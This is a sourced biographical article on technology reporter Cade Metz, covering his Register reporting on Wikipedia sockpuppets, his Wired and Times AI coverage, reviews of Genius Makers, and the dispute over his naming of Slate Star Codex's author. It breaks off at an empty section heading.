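# Cade Metz: career and reporting from The Register and Wired to The New York Times

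## Duke, PC Magazine and The Register

Cade Metz is an American technology reporter who covers artificial intelligence for The New York Times and wrote *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the people behind deep learning. He graduated from Duke University in 1994 and worked at *PC Magazine* for about a decade. He then became US editor of the British technology site The Register, moved from there to Wired as a senior staff writer, and joined the Times in 2017.

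AI became Metz's beat, the subject he was assigned to cover continuously, only at Wired. Most of what he has covered since then depends on neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many numerical connections in response to examples. A neural network can learn to recognise a cat without being given rules for doing so. It makes a guess about a photograph, and a training procedure then shifts the connections slightly so that the next guess is closer. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

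### Education and first jobs

Metz majored in English at Duke and also took mathematics and programming courses. His honours thesis was a novella. In the summers he worked as a programmer at IBM, where his father was an engineer. His father helped develop the barcode found on groceries, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Cade Metz*.

His old department at Duke University interviewed him for *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021), which came out on the same day as his book. He said the degree had taught him to study human behaviour and the way people piece words together, both of which he uses as a reporter, and had given him the sensibilities of a fiction writer. He had also taken some undergraduate programming courses and worked summer programming jobs, but he told the interviewer that his knowledge of technology comes from talking to people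 every day.

After graduation he moved to New York and took a job as a researcher at *PC Magazine*. Six months later the magazine made him a writer. He had arrived near its height: the print circulation of *PC Magazine* peaked at 1.2 million in the late 1990s, then fell to about half that before the publisher ended the print edition with the issue of January 2009. (The museum's biography calls the magazine defunct, but the website outlived the paper.)

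The biographies give no year for his departure. A decade counted from 1994 would end in about 2004 or 2005, and his bylines are consistent with that. His author page on Channel Insider, a trade site that then belonged to the same publisher, lists an article on the closing of 321 Studios, a maker of DVD-copying software that shut down in August 2004. The other articles on the page cover a new version of a news-feed reader and a computer maker's arrangements for technical support.

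### The Register

Metz then moved to the West Coast to become US editor of The Register. He was very probably at the site by the end of 2007, because in his 1 October 2008 story there, *Emails show journalist rigged Wikipedia's naked shorts*, he calls a December 2007 article "our initial story".

The Register is a British science and technology news site with a worldwide readership and the motto "Biting the hand that feeds IT". It covers the computer industry somewhat like a tabloid, with puns, nicknames and open mockery of the people in its stories. *Wikipedia kills Greatest Show On Earth* (2008), for example, ran under the line "It was better than Cats" and referred to a "Wikinvestigation" and a "Wikicourtcase". The article was part of a running story about Wikipedia and the discount retailer Overstock.com, which combined jokes with reporting and is a good example of how Metz worked in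 those years.

### Wikipedia, Overstock.com and naked short selling

The quarrel began on Wall Street. A short sale lets a trader profit when a share price falls. The trader borrows 100 shares, sells them at $20, buys 100 back at $15 and returns them to the lender, keeping $500 less costs. In a naked short sale, the trader skips the borrowing. Under the rules of the time, delivery was due three days after the sale, and the seller failed to deliver, leaving the buyer with something closer to an IOU than a share. US regulators did not forbid this in every case, but they forbade using it to manipulate a price.

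Patrick Byrne, the chief executive of Overstock, had campaigned against the practice since early 2005. He argued that traders were doing it on a huge scale, that the undelivered shares pushed prices down, and that a seller who drove a company out of business would never have to deliver the shares. In February 2007 Overstock filed a $3.48 billion lawsuit against twelve New York brokerage firms. Much of the financial press treated Byrne as a crank, and The Register conceded in its own coverage that it had done the same.

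One of his harshest critics was Gary Weiss, a former BusinessWeek reporter who wrote a column for Forbes.com. Weiss (2007), on his own blog, called the theory a ready excuse for badly run companies and pointed to Overstock's share price. The company had just dropped off the official "threshold" list of stocks, and Byrne's side took being on that list as a sign of naked shorting. If short sellers had been holding the shares down and were now buying them back, the price should have risen, but it had fallen 37 per cent in about a week. When Overstock returned to the list nine days later, the price was up 7 per cent. This is weak evidence against Byrne's theory, because it covers one stock over a few weeks and Weiss himself attributed much of the fall to bad news from the company.

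Anyone can edit Wikipedia's articles, and most editors use a pseudonym. Volunteer administrators can block accounts. The site's rules forbid sockpuppeting, which means running a second account while posing as a different person, and "outing", which means publishing the real name behind an account. These rules conflict when someone suspects that an interested party is writing an article under a false identity, because the accuser can hardly make the case without outing the suspect.

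Judd Bagley, an online journalist who had interviewed Byrne, became involved in the dispute after agreeing to host Byrne's slides on naked shorting. In January 2006, according to The Register's *Wikipedia black helicopters circle Utah's Traverse Mountain* (2007), his server logs showed that a visitor had reached the slides from Wikipedia. Someone had added a link to them in the article on naked shorting, and an unnamed editor had removed it. Bagley restored the link, the same editor removed it a few hours later, and both did the same again. Bagley came to believe that the editor was Weiss, and that Weiss was also behind an account named Mantanmoreland. He later joined Overstock and published his accusations on his own website.

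The December 2007 article that reported all this opened with a Wikipedia block rather than with finance. The Register reported that in early September Wikipedia had stopped edits from Overstock and from about 1,000 homes in Traverse Mountain, Utah, to silence one resident, Bagley, who had not edited the site for more than a year. A neighbour, Cory Hogan, tried one evening to add to the article on Dick Cheney and found that he was blocked. The choice of opening reflects Metz's novella writing, and phrases such as "totalitarian attitudes" and "ruling clique" are in The Register's house style.

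Twelve days later, a local newspaper, the Deseret Morning News, covered the same events in *Wikipedia blocks users in Lehi neighborhood* (2007). Hogan confirmed what had happened to him, but the newspaper put the number of people affected at several hundred. Wikipedia's spokesman, David Gerard, said that Bagley had been promoting his business, had used an open proxy (a relay that hides where a user is) and was believed to have kept editing despite earlier blocks. Bagley denied promoting Overstock and said he had not edited since the summer of 2006. The neighbourhood's internet provider said that it ran no open proxies and that many households instead shared one public address. This supports The Register's account of the proxy, but the motive for the block remains in dispute.

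Bagley had also behaved worse than the opening suggests. Consumerist's *Overstock.com CEO* (2008) described him using dozens of Wikipedia identities to change the Overstock article and harass editors before the site blocked the company. *In the news* (2007), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, summarised the Register story, including its report that Bagley had sent administrators files containing spyware that let him track who opened them. In February 2007, Talking Biz News' *Overstock CEO gets creepy with attacks on biz reporters* (2007) had relayed a Bloomberg columnist's complaint that people who searched for Weiss's name were getting advertisements for Bagley's site. The Register reported the spyware and printed Wikipedia's reply, but the reply came after four pages of the case against Wikipedia.

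The better evidence in the December article came from two Wikipedia editors who spoke under their own names. Dan Tobias, who refused to take Bagley's side, described a proposal to forbid links to any site on a list of "BADSITES", which included Bagley's. He thought other editors had greatly exaggerated the danger, and after he and others objected, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the panel of volunteers that rules on disputes, declined to adopt an official ban. Charles Ainsworth, one of the site's most productive writers, told The Register that nobody outside an inner circle could edit the articles on Byrne, Weiss or naked shorting. When he tried to change the one on Weiss, an administrator banned him for 24 hours. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, endorsed the ban in writing, using the words "shoot on sight". These passages support a claim about how administrators treated dissent, and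 that claim doesn't depend on who Mantanmoreland was.

### What Wikipedia concluded

The Arbitration Committee closed its case on the Mantanmoreland account in March 2008. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008), the committee said that it could not reach a "definitive conclusion" on sockpuppeting, although the evidence as a whole was "suggestive of or consistent with a relationship between the two accounts". It did not say who was behind them. The committee barred Mantanmoreland from the disputed subjects and told the account's owner, who denied the charge, to edit from one account only.

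In late May an administrator known as FT2 banned Mantanmoreland altogether, after catching the account's operator using another sockpuppet on the naked shorting article. The Register described this as the collapse of a cover-up (and dated the earlier restriction to April, a few weeks too late), but FT2 told the site that two people had brought an outside feud to Wikipedia, which had dealt with both of them routinely. David Yellope, the administrator who had led the investigation, went further than either the committee or FT2, saying that significant evidence tied the accounts to a real person. Two of them had begun editing on Indian time, he said, while "a well-known financial writer" was in India for his wedding.

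### The emails

In October 2008, after Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and regulators had turned against naked shorting, Metz published the story that named Weiss outright. His new evidence was a set of emails from the work computer of a man whom Bagley had accused of collaborating with Weiss. The man's brother, who ran a mortgage office in New Jersey, had fired him and kept the computer. Byrne visited the brother, who let him take the computer but declined the $10,000 he offered for it. Metz disclosed all of this in the story. He also disclosed that The Register had seen the emails before its December article but had held them back because the brother did not want them public. That may explain the earlier article's confident tone.

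By Metz's account, Weiss made clear in one email that he had just edited the article on naked shorting, and he attached the text with his changes. Wikipedia's public edit history attributes those changes to Mantanmoreland. Other changes, made a few hours earlier, came from the same internet address as the one in the header of Weiss's emails. This evidence is much stronger than the Indian hours. Anyone could check the Wikipedia side of the match, but for the emails readers had to rely on Metz and on a computer that had passed through the hands of Weiss's chief opponent.

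The article's other link was much weaker. Mantanmoreland had written an entry on a church in Greenwich Village, and for four months the only other edit to it came from an address at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which oversees the delivery of shares on Wall Street. Metz wrote that Weiss "may have edited the site from inside" the DTCC. A single edit from a company's network does not show who made it. A DTCC spokesman said that Weiss had never worked for the company or been in its offices, and that its technicians found the edit history inconclusive.

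As late as the week before publication, Weiss told The Register that he had never edited Wikipedia. He also denied any connection with the DTCC, and Metz printed both denials. Metz's wording was less careful than his sourcing. Near the top of the article, he writes that the emails "indicate" that Weiss is behind the account, but further down he states as fact that Weiss "created" it. The headline states that Weiss rigged the articles, and the line accompanying it declared Byrne "vindicated", which also went further than the evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission had moved against abusive naked shorting in September, but its order did not show that the practice caused Lehman's collapse, much less that it explained Overstock's troubles.

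The Register published one correction. Citing other emails, Metz had reported that Mantanmoreland's strongest defender among the administrators, known as SlimVirgin, was at King's College, Cambridge, at the same time as Byrne. The first version called her a "classmate"; the corrected version said she had indicated that she was a student there alongside him. She did not respond to his requests for comment. Metz used only her pseudonym but put a name to Mantanmoreland. He later faced a similar decision, far more publicly, when he named the author of the blog Slate Star Codex in the Times.

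Metz told Duke University that while working at The Register he realised how much he loved "news" and covering new technology and the people who make it. He said that engineers do not get written about often enough and that people somewhat misunderstand them.

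## Wired, the move to The New York Times, and Genius Makers

Metz joined Wired, a San Francisco magazine about technology, business and culture, in about 2011 and was a senior staff writer there for about six years. The author note on Penguin Australia's page for *Genius Makers* lists his subjects as Google, Facebook, artificial intelligence and bitcoin. In his early years at the magazine, he often wrote about the infrastructure of the big web companies, such as data centres, networks and databases.

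### From databases to neural networks

In November 2012 he profiled Spanner, the database that Google runs across its data centres worldwide. VentureBeat (2012), which covered the profile the same day, described a single database spread over hundreds of data centres that routes around an outage without human help. A database this spread out can record changes in the wrong order if its computers' clocks disagree. Suppose a bank's computers record a deposit in Ireland and, a moment later, a withdrawal in Oregon. If the Oregon clock runs slightly slow, the withdrawal gets the earlier time and the account looks overdrawn. To prevent this, Google installed GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and Spanner's clock gives a range within which the true time must fall. The database waits until that range has passed before it confirms a change, so a later change always gets a later time.

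Google's engineers had already published the design. In *Spanner* (2012), Epstein, Fikes and colleagues called it the first system to distribute data at global scale and still keep transactions in a consistent order. Metz interviewed Andrew Fikes and turned the conference paper into a story for general readers. He emphasized Spanner's size, and the headline called it the largest single database on Earth.

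Neural networks need huge amounts of data and processing power, which Google's data centres supplied. Some of the same people worked on both the infrastructure and neural networks. Jeff Dean, one of Spanner's designers, had written his undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990 (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). In 2012 he began working with Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor who had defended neural networks for decades. A reporter who covered Google's infrastructure was therefore likely to come across deep learning early. In an interview printed with John Gilbey's review of *Genius Makers* (2021) in Times Higher Education, Metz said he "first discovered the characters at the heart of my book" while he was at Wired.

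In March 2016 Metz was in Seoul to watch AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, play the champion Lee Sedol at Go. The board game has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind had fed 30 million moves into a deep neural network, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn*, and AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself to find out which moves worked. It won the match 4–1. In his report on the fourth game, Metz took Lee's only win as a sign that the machine had not completely outstripped human players, according to Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016).

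He later built an article around two moves, AlphaGo's 37th in the second game and Lee's 78th in the fourth. Google, which had built AlphaGo and organised the match, estimated the chance of a human playing each move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games how rare move 37 was, but chose it because its games against itself favoured the move. Metz thought the match mattered because a machine had found a good move outside human practice and a human had then done the same. His feature on Google's pursuit of Go made the cover of the magazine.

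A month later Wired published his *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*. OpenAI was then a four-month-old laboratory that had produced very little but promised to give its research away. Metz interviewed Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, about how it had hired researchers whom Google and Facebook also wanted. According to getAbstract's summary, the article weighed the rewards of breaking the big companies' control of AI research against the risks of giving that research to everyone.

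### The appointment at the Times

Dean Murphy, business editor of The New York Times, announced Metz's hiring in a memo to the newsroom the month before Metz started in 2017, and Talking Biz News published it. Metz was to be the "emerging technologies reporter" in the San Francisco bureau. Murphy wrote that Metz read technical papers for fun and understood them, had taken an AI class with Facebook employees, and knew what TensorFlow was (Google's software for building neural networks). Metz could also explain difficult technology in plain English, a skill Murphy thought might come partly from his degree and the fiction and plays he wrote on the side. Mike Isaac, a Times reporter who had worked with Metz at Wired, recalled that Metz had advised him on how to report out a tip from inside a company Metz knew well, which helped Isaac land the story.

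Metz told Duke University that "emerging technology" covered driverless cars, robotics and virtual reality as well as AI, and Murphy's memo mentioned quantum computing as the wave he expected next. According to the memo, Metz was already working on a narrative book about a small group of AI researchers who had moved into the world's biggest technology companies. He therefore spent about four years covering these companies for a newspaper while needing their researchers' cooperation for a book. That gave him unusual access, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the people he was writing about.

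### Genius Makers: sources and argument

Dutton published *Genius Makers: The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World* on 16 March 2021. Metz told Duke University that his articles, usually 1,200 to 3,000 words long, gave a glimpse of a subject, and that a book let him give the full picture. Calum Chace, who reviewed the book on his own site, wrote that it draws on 400 interviews Metz did over eight years for Wired and the Times, plus another 100 for the book itself.

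*Genius Makers* argues that a small group of researchers kept working on neural networks while most of their field thought the idea was dead, and that the technology industry then bought them up. The first chapter, which appears on Random House's page for the book, starts in July 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist, showed reporters a computer that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. After about fifty cards it was nearly always correct. He called the system a Perceptron and went on to build a machine for it with 400 light sensors, each covering one spot on a printed letter. If a spot was black more often than white on cards showing the letter A, the machine gave that spot a high weight. It then recognised a new card as an A if most of the heavily weighted spots were black. The machine was only marginally effective even on printed letters,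 and it could not read handwriting.

The Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later complained that reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Metz includes this complaint against his own newspaper, but also reports that Rosenblatt had told the press that a Perceptron might one day clone itself and explore distant planets. The chapter shows well how a scientist and the press can exaggerate a result together.

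Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and became one of the founders of AI as a field, doubted that neural networks could do anything beyond such simple tasks. By the early 1970s, Metz writes, the idea was "all but dead". (The chapter has at least one slip: it says that Minsky, as an undergraduate, built an early neural network partly from pieces of an old B-52. He left Harvard in 1950, and the B-52 first flew in 1952.)

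Minsky's side, the "symbolists", wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, while Rosenblatt's heirs, the "connectionists", had the machine learn from examples. For decades the symbolists had most of the jobs and prestige. Metz also shows how they suffered when this reversed. The Substack writer muellerfreitag retells the book's story of Chris Brockett, a linguist who had spent nearly seven years writing language rules by hand. When he realised that machine learning would make the rules useless, he had a panic attack, and his colleagues took him to hospital because they thought it was a heart attack.

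The book has more than a dozen main characters, including Yann LeCun, who went to Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. James Fallows (2021) observed in *Robotic futures*, his review for the Times, that Hinton and Demis Hassabis stand out. Hinton has a back condition that has kept him from sitting down since 2005. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind and wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, although definitions vary.

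### The auction at Lake Tahoe

According to Lauren Finkle's write-up of Metz's appearance on the chipmaker Nvidia's podcast, he opens the book with his favourite anecdote, the story of how Hinton and two students sold themselves to Google.

Companies had begun to notice Hinton's group a few years earlier. He told a University of Edinburgh interviewer that two of his students had shown in 2009 that neural networks were slightly better than existing technology at the first stage of speech recognition, and that Google had put the method into Android phones by 2012. That year two other students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet with his help. The network recognised objects in photographs and won the field's main competition by a wide margin. Hinton recalled in a 2025 conversation, summarised in TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, that Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics chips in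 his bedroom at his parents' house.

The Chinese search company Baidu then offered Hinton $12 million for a three-year contract, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, a retelling of the book. His students thought they could get more by selling a company than by taking jobs. Hinton explained in 2025 that there is about ten times more money for acquisitions than for salaries. The three of them formed DNNresearch, which had no product and no other staff. After talking to a lawyer in Toronto, Hinton decided to auction the company.

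He held the auction in December 2012 from his room at Harrah's, a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small independent company. They submitted bids through Gmail, which Google owned. Bidding opened at $12 million, and each new bid had to add at least $1 million, according to a retelling on Coinlive. According to Metz, the auction would end if an hour passed without a higher bid. DeepMind, which had little cash and offered its own shares, dropped out, as did Microsoft. Google and Baidu kept bidding against each other.

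Hinton suspended the bidding for the night at $44 million. The next day he sold the company to Google and told the bidders the auction was over. None of them had run out of money, but Hinton later admitted to Metz that he had wanted to go to Google all along. Baidu's representative had already guessed that Hinton's back would keep him from travelling to China.

The seller stopped at $44 million, though the company could probably have sold for more. (Metz's first chapter gives the price as $44 million, but the Los Angeles Times review of the book gives $43 million.) That is nearly $15 million for each of the three people. In 2014 Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, which, as Chace notes, had 50 employees and no revenue. That is $13 million per employee. The two deals support Metz's claim that the companies were buying people rather than products.

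### Reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. The Los Angeles Times review, *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021), called it excellent and recommended it to policymakers and judges. Craig S. Smith (2021), in his Washington Post review, *Book World*, praised its portraits and restraint. In extracts on the review site Book Marks, he also says that Metz leaves people out and overlooks contributions, though he thought this would bother only readers who already knew the outline of the story.

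Insiders disagreed about how much of the book was new. muellerfreitag, who had co-founded a company with one of Hinton's former doctoral students, found few revelations for people active in the field. V. Jagannathan wrote in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* that he had worked in AI for four decades, mostly on the symbolist side, and had known nothing of how the change to deep learning came about. Gilbey, a computer scientist at Aberystwyth University, had met at least four of the people in the book and recognised them in Metz's descriptions, which he took as a sign that the rest was probably accurate too. This is decent evidence that the portraits are accurate, but little evidence that Metz chose the right people or gave the right reasons for their success.

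The harshest review came from John Thornhill, innovation editor of the Financial Times. In *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, he credited Metz with "extensive access and meticulous research" but complained that Metz had hardly explored the most contentious issues in the depth they deserved. Thornhill named the shortage of women and Black researchers, the models' limits and energy use, and the ambition to build AGI, which he thought Metz had left largely unchallenged.

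### Ethics, women and AGI

Metz addresses ethics in the book. He describes how a Google system labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and how a filter meant to catch pornography wrongly flagged far more pictures of Black people than of white people. He connects such failures to the people who built and trained the systems, most of whom were white men. The book also covers deepfakes, the use of social media to manipulate elections, and the military's interest in autonomous weapons. Gilbey thought that Metz had set out clearly how these problems arose and "doesn't pull his punches". Thornhill cites the book's report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, all men, among 5,500 at a conference, but complains that Metz does not follow through on the consequences. He is persuasive on that narrower point, because a book organised around careers has no natural place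 to follow the people whom a faulty system harms.

The objection about women is harder to answer. Kirkus Reviews' very favourable review of *Genius Makers* describes the cast as "brilliant men (mostly)". The women whom reviewers mention are Gebru, her fellow researcher Margaret Mitchell, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Gender Shades project is also in the book, according to Book DNA. All three are known for exposing or criticising bias in AI. To some extent Metz was recording the field as it was, but he also chose whose careers to focus on.

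Reviewers disagreed about the book's position on AGI. The Los Angeles Times concluded that Metz "clearly sides" with those who think AGI may never come, or not for a long time, while Kirkus Reviews found the book a convincing case that genuine AI was on the horizon. Chace complained that Metz never gives his own assessment of how far AI has advanced, and this is probably the most accurate of the three readings. Metz reports, for example, that Hassabis thought superintelligence possible and dangerous but many years away, but he does not assess that belief, so readers can find support for either side. This is a defensible choice for a reporter, but it means that nobody in the book has to justify a forecast. According to Chace, Hassabis thought AGI might arrive by the end of the century, while Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought it might take only a couple of decades, a difference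 that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

Fallows noted in passing that the book is more about the people who built AI than about the technology or its effects. That focus affects the book's thesis. Hinton's laboratory had a motto, "old ideas or new", which meant that a researcher who believed in an idea should keep working on it until someone proved it wrong. This makes a good story when the idea works, but many stubborn researchers have been wrong. The main changes between Rosenblatt and AlexNet were more data and faster chips, as Metz knew well from years of writing about data centres. By his account, Google's deep learning researchers asked for 40,000 graphics chips in 2014, and after some resistance the company spent $130 million on them, about three times what it had paid for Hinton and his students. But the book opens with the auction of Hinton's company,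 and most reviews retell the auction and leave out the chips.

Chace also wished that Metz had tried harder to explain how the technology works. The criticism is fair for the later systems, but the pages on the Perceptron explain a learning machine clearly without mathematics.

### Where the book stops

The last advance in Chace's outline of the book is BERT, a Google language model from 2018. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, twenty months after publication, and Hinton left Google in 2023. In its description of the book, the publisher still calls OpenAI a new laboratory founded by Elon Musk.

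Metz's choice of main subjects has held up well. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, which he discusses in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and Hassabis shared the prize in chemistry. Other writers have since continued the story. Sebastian Mallaby published *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis that Thornhill praised, in 2026. In October 2026 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, published a history that runs from 2015 to the present. Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of those years as the time when "the human monopoly on intelligence ended".

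## The Slate Star Codex article and the dispute over it

Slate Star Codex was the blog of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. He started it in 2013 and published 1,557 posts on science, medicine, politics and AI, many of them very long. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) reprinted a typical passage, which sorts Americans into tribes by their habits as much as their opinions. In it, the Red Tribe drives SUVs and drinks Coca-Cola, while the Blue Tribe drives Priuses and drinks fancy bottled water.

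The blog was one of the main meeting places of the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded LessWrong, another of the blogs the community formed around. Rationalists try to hold their beliefs as probabilities and adjust them as evidence comes in, which they call Bayesian reasoning. Many worry about existential risk from AI, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. According to Aaronson, leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the AI safety movement. The community also had readers and sympathisers among the leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

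### From the first interviews to publication

A reader of Slate Star Codex suggested the blog to a Times reporter as a subject, and by June 2020 Metz was interviewing people about it. He told Aaronson, who knew him from his coverage of quantum computing, that he was interested partly because the rationalists had been alarmed about the coronavirus early. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had promised a mostly positive piece, but had also discovered Alexander's surname and was going to print it.

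Alexander told the Times that he would delete the blog unless it promised to leave out his name. He gave the Times very little time to answer, then deleted everything and posted an explanation, which about 513,000 people read. He asked them to complain to a technology editor, who received hundreds or thousands of emails, and about 7,500 people signed a petition. Metz later wrote that readers of the blog had posted his address and phone number on Twitter. Aaronson, in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* (2020), opposed printing the name but called Metz decent and well-meaning.

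The Times published nothing about the blog that year. By January 2021 Alexander had left his job at a clinic and was starting his own practice. That month he returned to blogging with Astral Codex Ten. His first post, *Still Alive* (2021), ended with his full name, Scott Siskind. He apologised for the ultimatum and the flood of emails, and told his readers that the article had not begun as a hit piece.

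"Silicon Valley's Safe Space" appeared on 13 February. Metz presented the blog as the centre of the rationalist community and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He wrote that it valued free speech so highly that it gave room to white supremacists and neo-fascists, and that investors and founders read it closely. He argued that readers should care because the decisions of such people eventually affect millions. Metz also wrote that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, shared the rationalists' fear that AI could turn against humanity, and so felt they were among the few prepared to build it safely.

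Alexander replied the same day with *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), in which he called the piece retaliation for embarrassing the paper and suspected that Metz had not wanted to write it. He had little evidence beyond warnings from unnamed people "in the know". Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of Gawker, dismissed the theory in *My New Band Is* (2021). She argued that Times reporters have several other stories to write and do not plot against a blogger most of their colleagues have never heard of.

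Tanner Greer, an essayist who had helped organise the petition, agreed with her about the motive, though he thought the article was bad. In *The Framers and the Framed* (2021), he suggested that a reporter with little time had fitted an unfamiliar group into a story his newspaper already wanted to tell. This explanation is more plausible than revenge, but Greer's evidence about how the Times works comes from a former film editor and is of little use for judging the technology desk. Metz was still defending the article as his own work three years later, which counts against the idea that editors forced it on him.

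### The name

Metz gave his fullest defence of the article on 16 March 2024, in a conversation with Zack M. Davis, who disliked the article but had also criticised the rationalists. Davis published the conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024). He edited the transcript heavily for clarity, so the wording is partly Davis's.

Alexander hid his surname partly because psychiatrists are supposed to reveal little of themselves to patients, and because an earlier blog under his real name had probably lost him jobs. He had also received death threats, though he admitted that he could not show they were serious. He acknowledged that he had not hidden his name well, but he wanted to keep patients and employers who searched for it from immediately finding the blog.

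Metz told Davis that once a person is influential enough to write about, the Times withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He said the ethics of psychiatry were "his issue, not mine". Metz had found the blogger's name in less than five minutes, and he thought the paper would stop serving its purpose if it left out something so obvious.

Metz's five-minute search led from the blog to Alexander's surname, so it does not address the risk that a patient would search for the surname and find the blog through a Times article. Alexander's influence also does not explain what readers would have learned from his surname. When Metz named the owner of a Wikipedia account at The Register, the name was newsworthy because it suggested that an interested party was editing the articles, but Alexander's surname revealed nothing similar.

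The Times's rule on pseudonyms was also unclear. Four of its journalists wrote to Alexander to explain it, and each gave a different explanation. Aaronson argued that the paper had respected the street artist Banksy's pseudonym, but this was a poor example because, as one of his commenters pointed out, it had reported on an attempt to identify Banksy in 2016.

On the other side, the writer Will Wilkinson examined Alexander's return post at length. Eric Newcomer, who runs a newsletter about technology companies, summarised Wilkinson's analysis in *Weekend reading* (2021) as saying that Alexander alternated between admitting he had overreacted and defending the overreaction. The summary is accurate, and the post concedes that anonymity "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". But even if Alexander overreacted, the decision he was reacting to could still have been a bad one. Greer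 thought that Alexander would eventually have had to choose between psychiatry and public writing, and that the choice should have been his. Alexander made that choice under pressure and published his name himself before the Times printed it.

### The blog and its readers

Near the top of the article, Metz quotes the economist David Friedman praising the civil conversation on the site among people "from communist to anarcho-capitalist". Metz opens the next paragraph by writing that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists", and then returns to Friedman. A commenter under Greer's essay, evidently Friedman, complained that a careless reader would take the sentence about neo-fascists as a paraphrase of his words.

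Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021), found the support for that sentence weak. The Times article's main evidence was a link on the blog to Nick Land, a philosopher whose writings on race appeal to white nationalists. Aaronson said the link dated from a time when Land was known mainly for writing about AI and philosophy, before he turned to neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy.

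Metz also wrote that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander made that comparison in 2014, about a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it out of context.

The article contained a factual error, although Aaronson conceded that it made no false statements and objected only to its insinuations. Metz wrote that James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired over a memo, had argued that the low number of women in technical jobs there was a result of "biological differences, not anything else". As Reason pointed out, Damore wrote in the memo that such differences "may in part explain" the gap. The error mattered because Metz used the memo to characterise a post that Alexander had published in the same week.

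Aaronson had told Metz that the blog could lead people away from extremism as well as towards it, and that Alexander had persuaded some readers not to vote for Donald Trump. The article didn't include either point or mention the early warnings about the coronavirus that had drawn Metz to the subject.

The journalist Kelsey Piper told Davis that she and Metz had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested checking its annual reader survey, or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz's article presented this as a demand that he "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Metz replied that he had checked the passage with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. Even if she did approve it, her suggestion was sensible. A survey of volunteers would not have settled the question, but it would have been better evidence than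 the presence of some unpleasant commenters.

The article's defenders made a more modest case. Spiers, who had read and valued the blog, thought that a short piece had oversimplified it, but said that people who appear in the news for the first time often notice only the unflattering parts. Newcomer thought Metz was right to pay attention to the blog's commenters, and admired his remark that Alexander's roundabout style left many readers wondering what Alexander believed. When Newcomer asked about the reaction, Metz told people to read the story, and those who had read it to "read it again".

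Greer pointed for comparison to a critical article about the blog by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, which The New Yorker published in July 2020. The rationalists largely accepted it as fair, so they could evidently tolerate criticism from a reporter who they felt had understood them. Metz told Davis that he did not think The New Yorker had been fair to his point of view.

### Charles Murray

In the most disputed passage, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* suggested that race and IQ were connected. He added that in another post Alexander had pointed out that Murray believed Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

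The first post was about poverty. Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could learn to write software, said that Murray did too, and noted that both favoured a guaranteed basic income. He correctly called this position unrelated to Murray's views on race, although the post does touch on heredity. Alexander wrote that neither man would "reduce all class differences to heredity", and Aaronson describes their common ground as "hereditarian leftism". The post was about class, but the Times told its readers only about Murray's views on race.

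Davis raised this with Metz and called it guilt by association. Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing his other views, but insisted that "what I wrote was true". He said that race and IQ came up often in the community and on the blog, with a good deal of "dancing around", and that the story left out much of the reporting behind it.

Each sentence is accurate by itself, but together they suggest an agreement about race that the post does not contain. If Metz had evidence that Alexander held such views, he needed to print it. Possible evidence came out after publication, when Topher Brennan posted screenshots of what he said was a 2014 email from Alexander. Newcomer reported that the email seemed to show Alexander privately finding value in reactionary writers while publicly keeping his distance from them, and suggested that he might believe in "human biodiversity",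 a theory many people consider racist. Brennan said the screenshots were real. Alexander declined to comment and told Newcomer that he had said nothing about the email. If the email is genuine, it makes Metz's suspicion more reasonable, but the post was still about basic income rather than race.

### Influence in Silicon Valley

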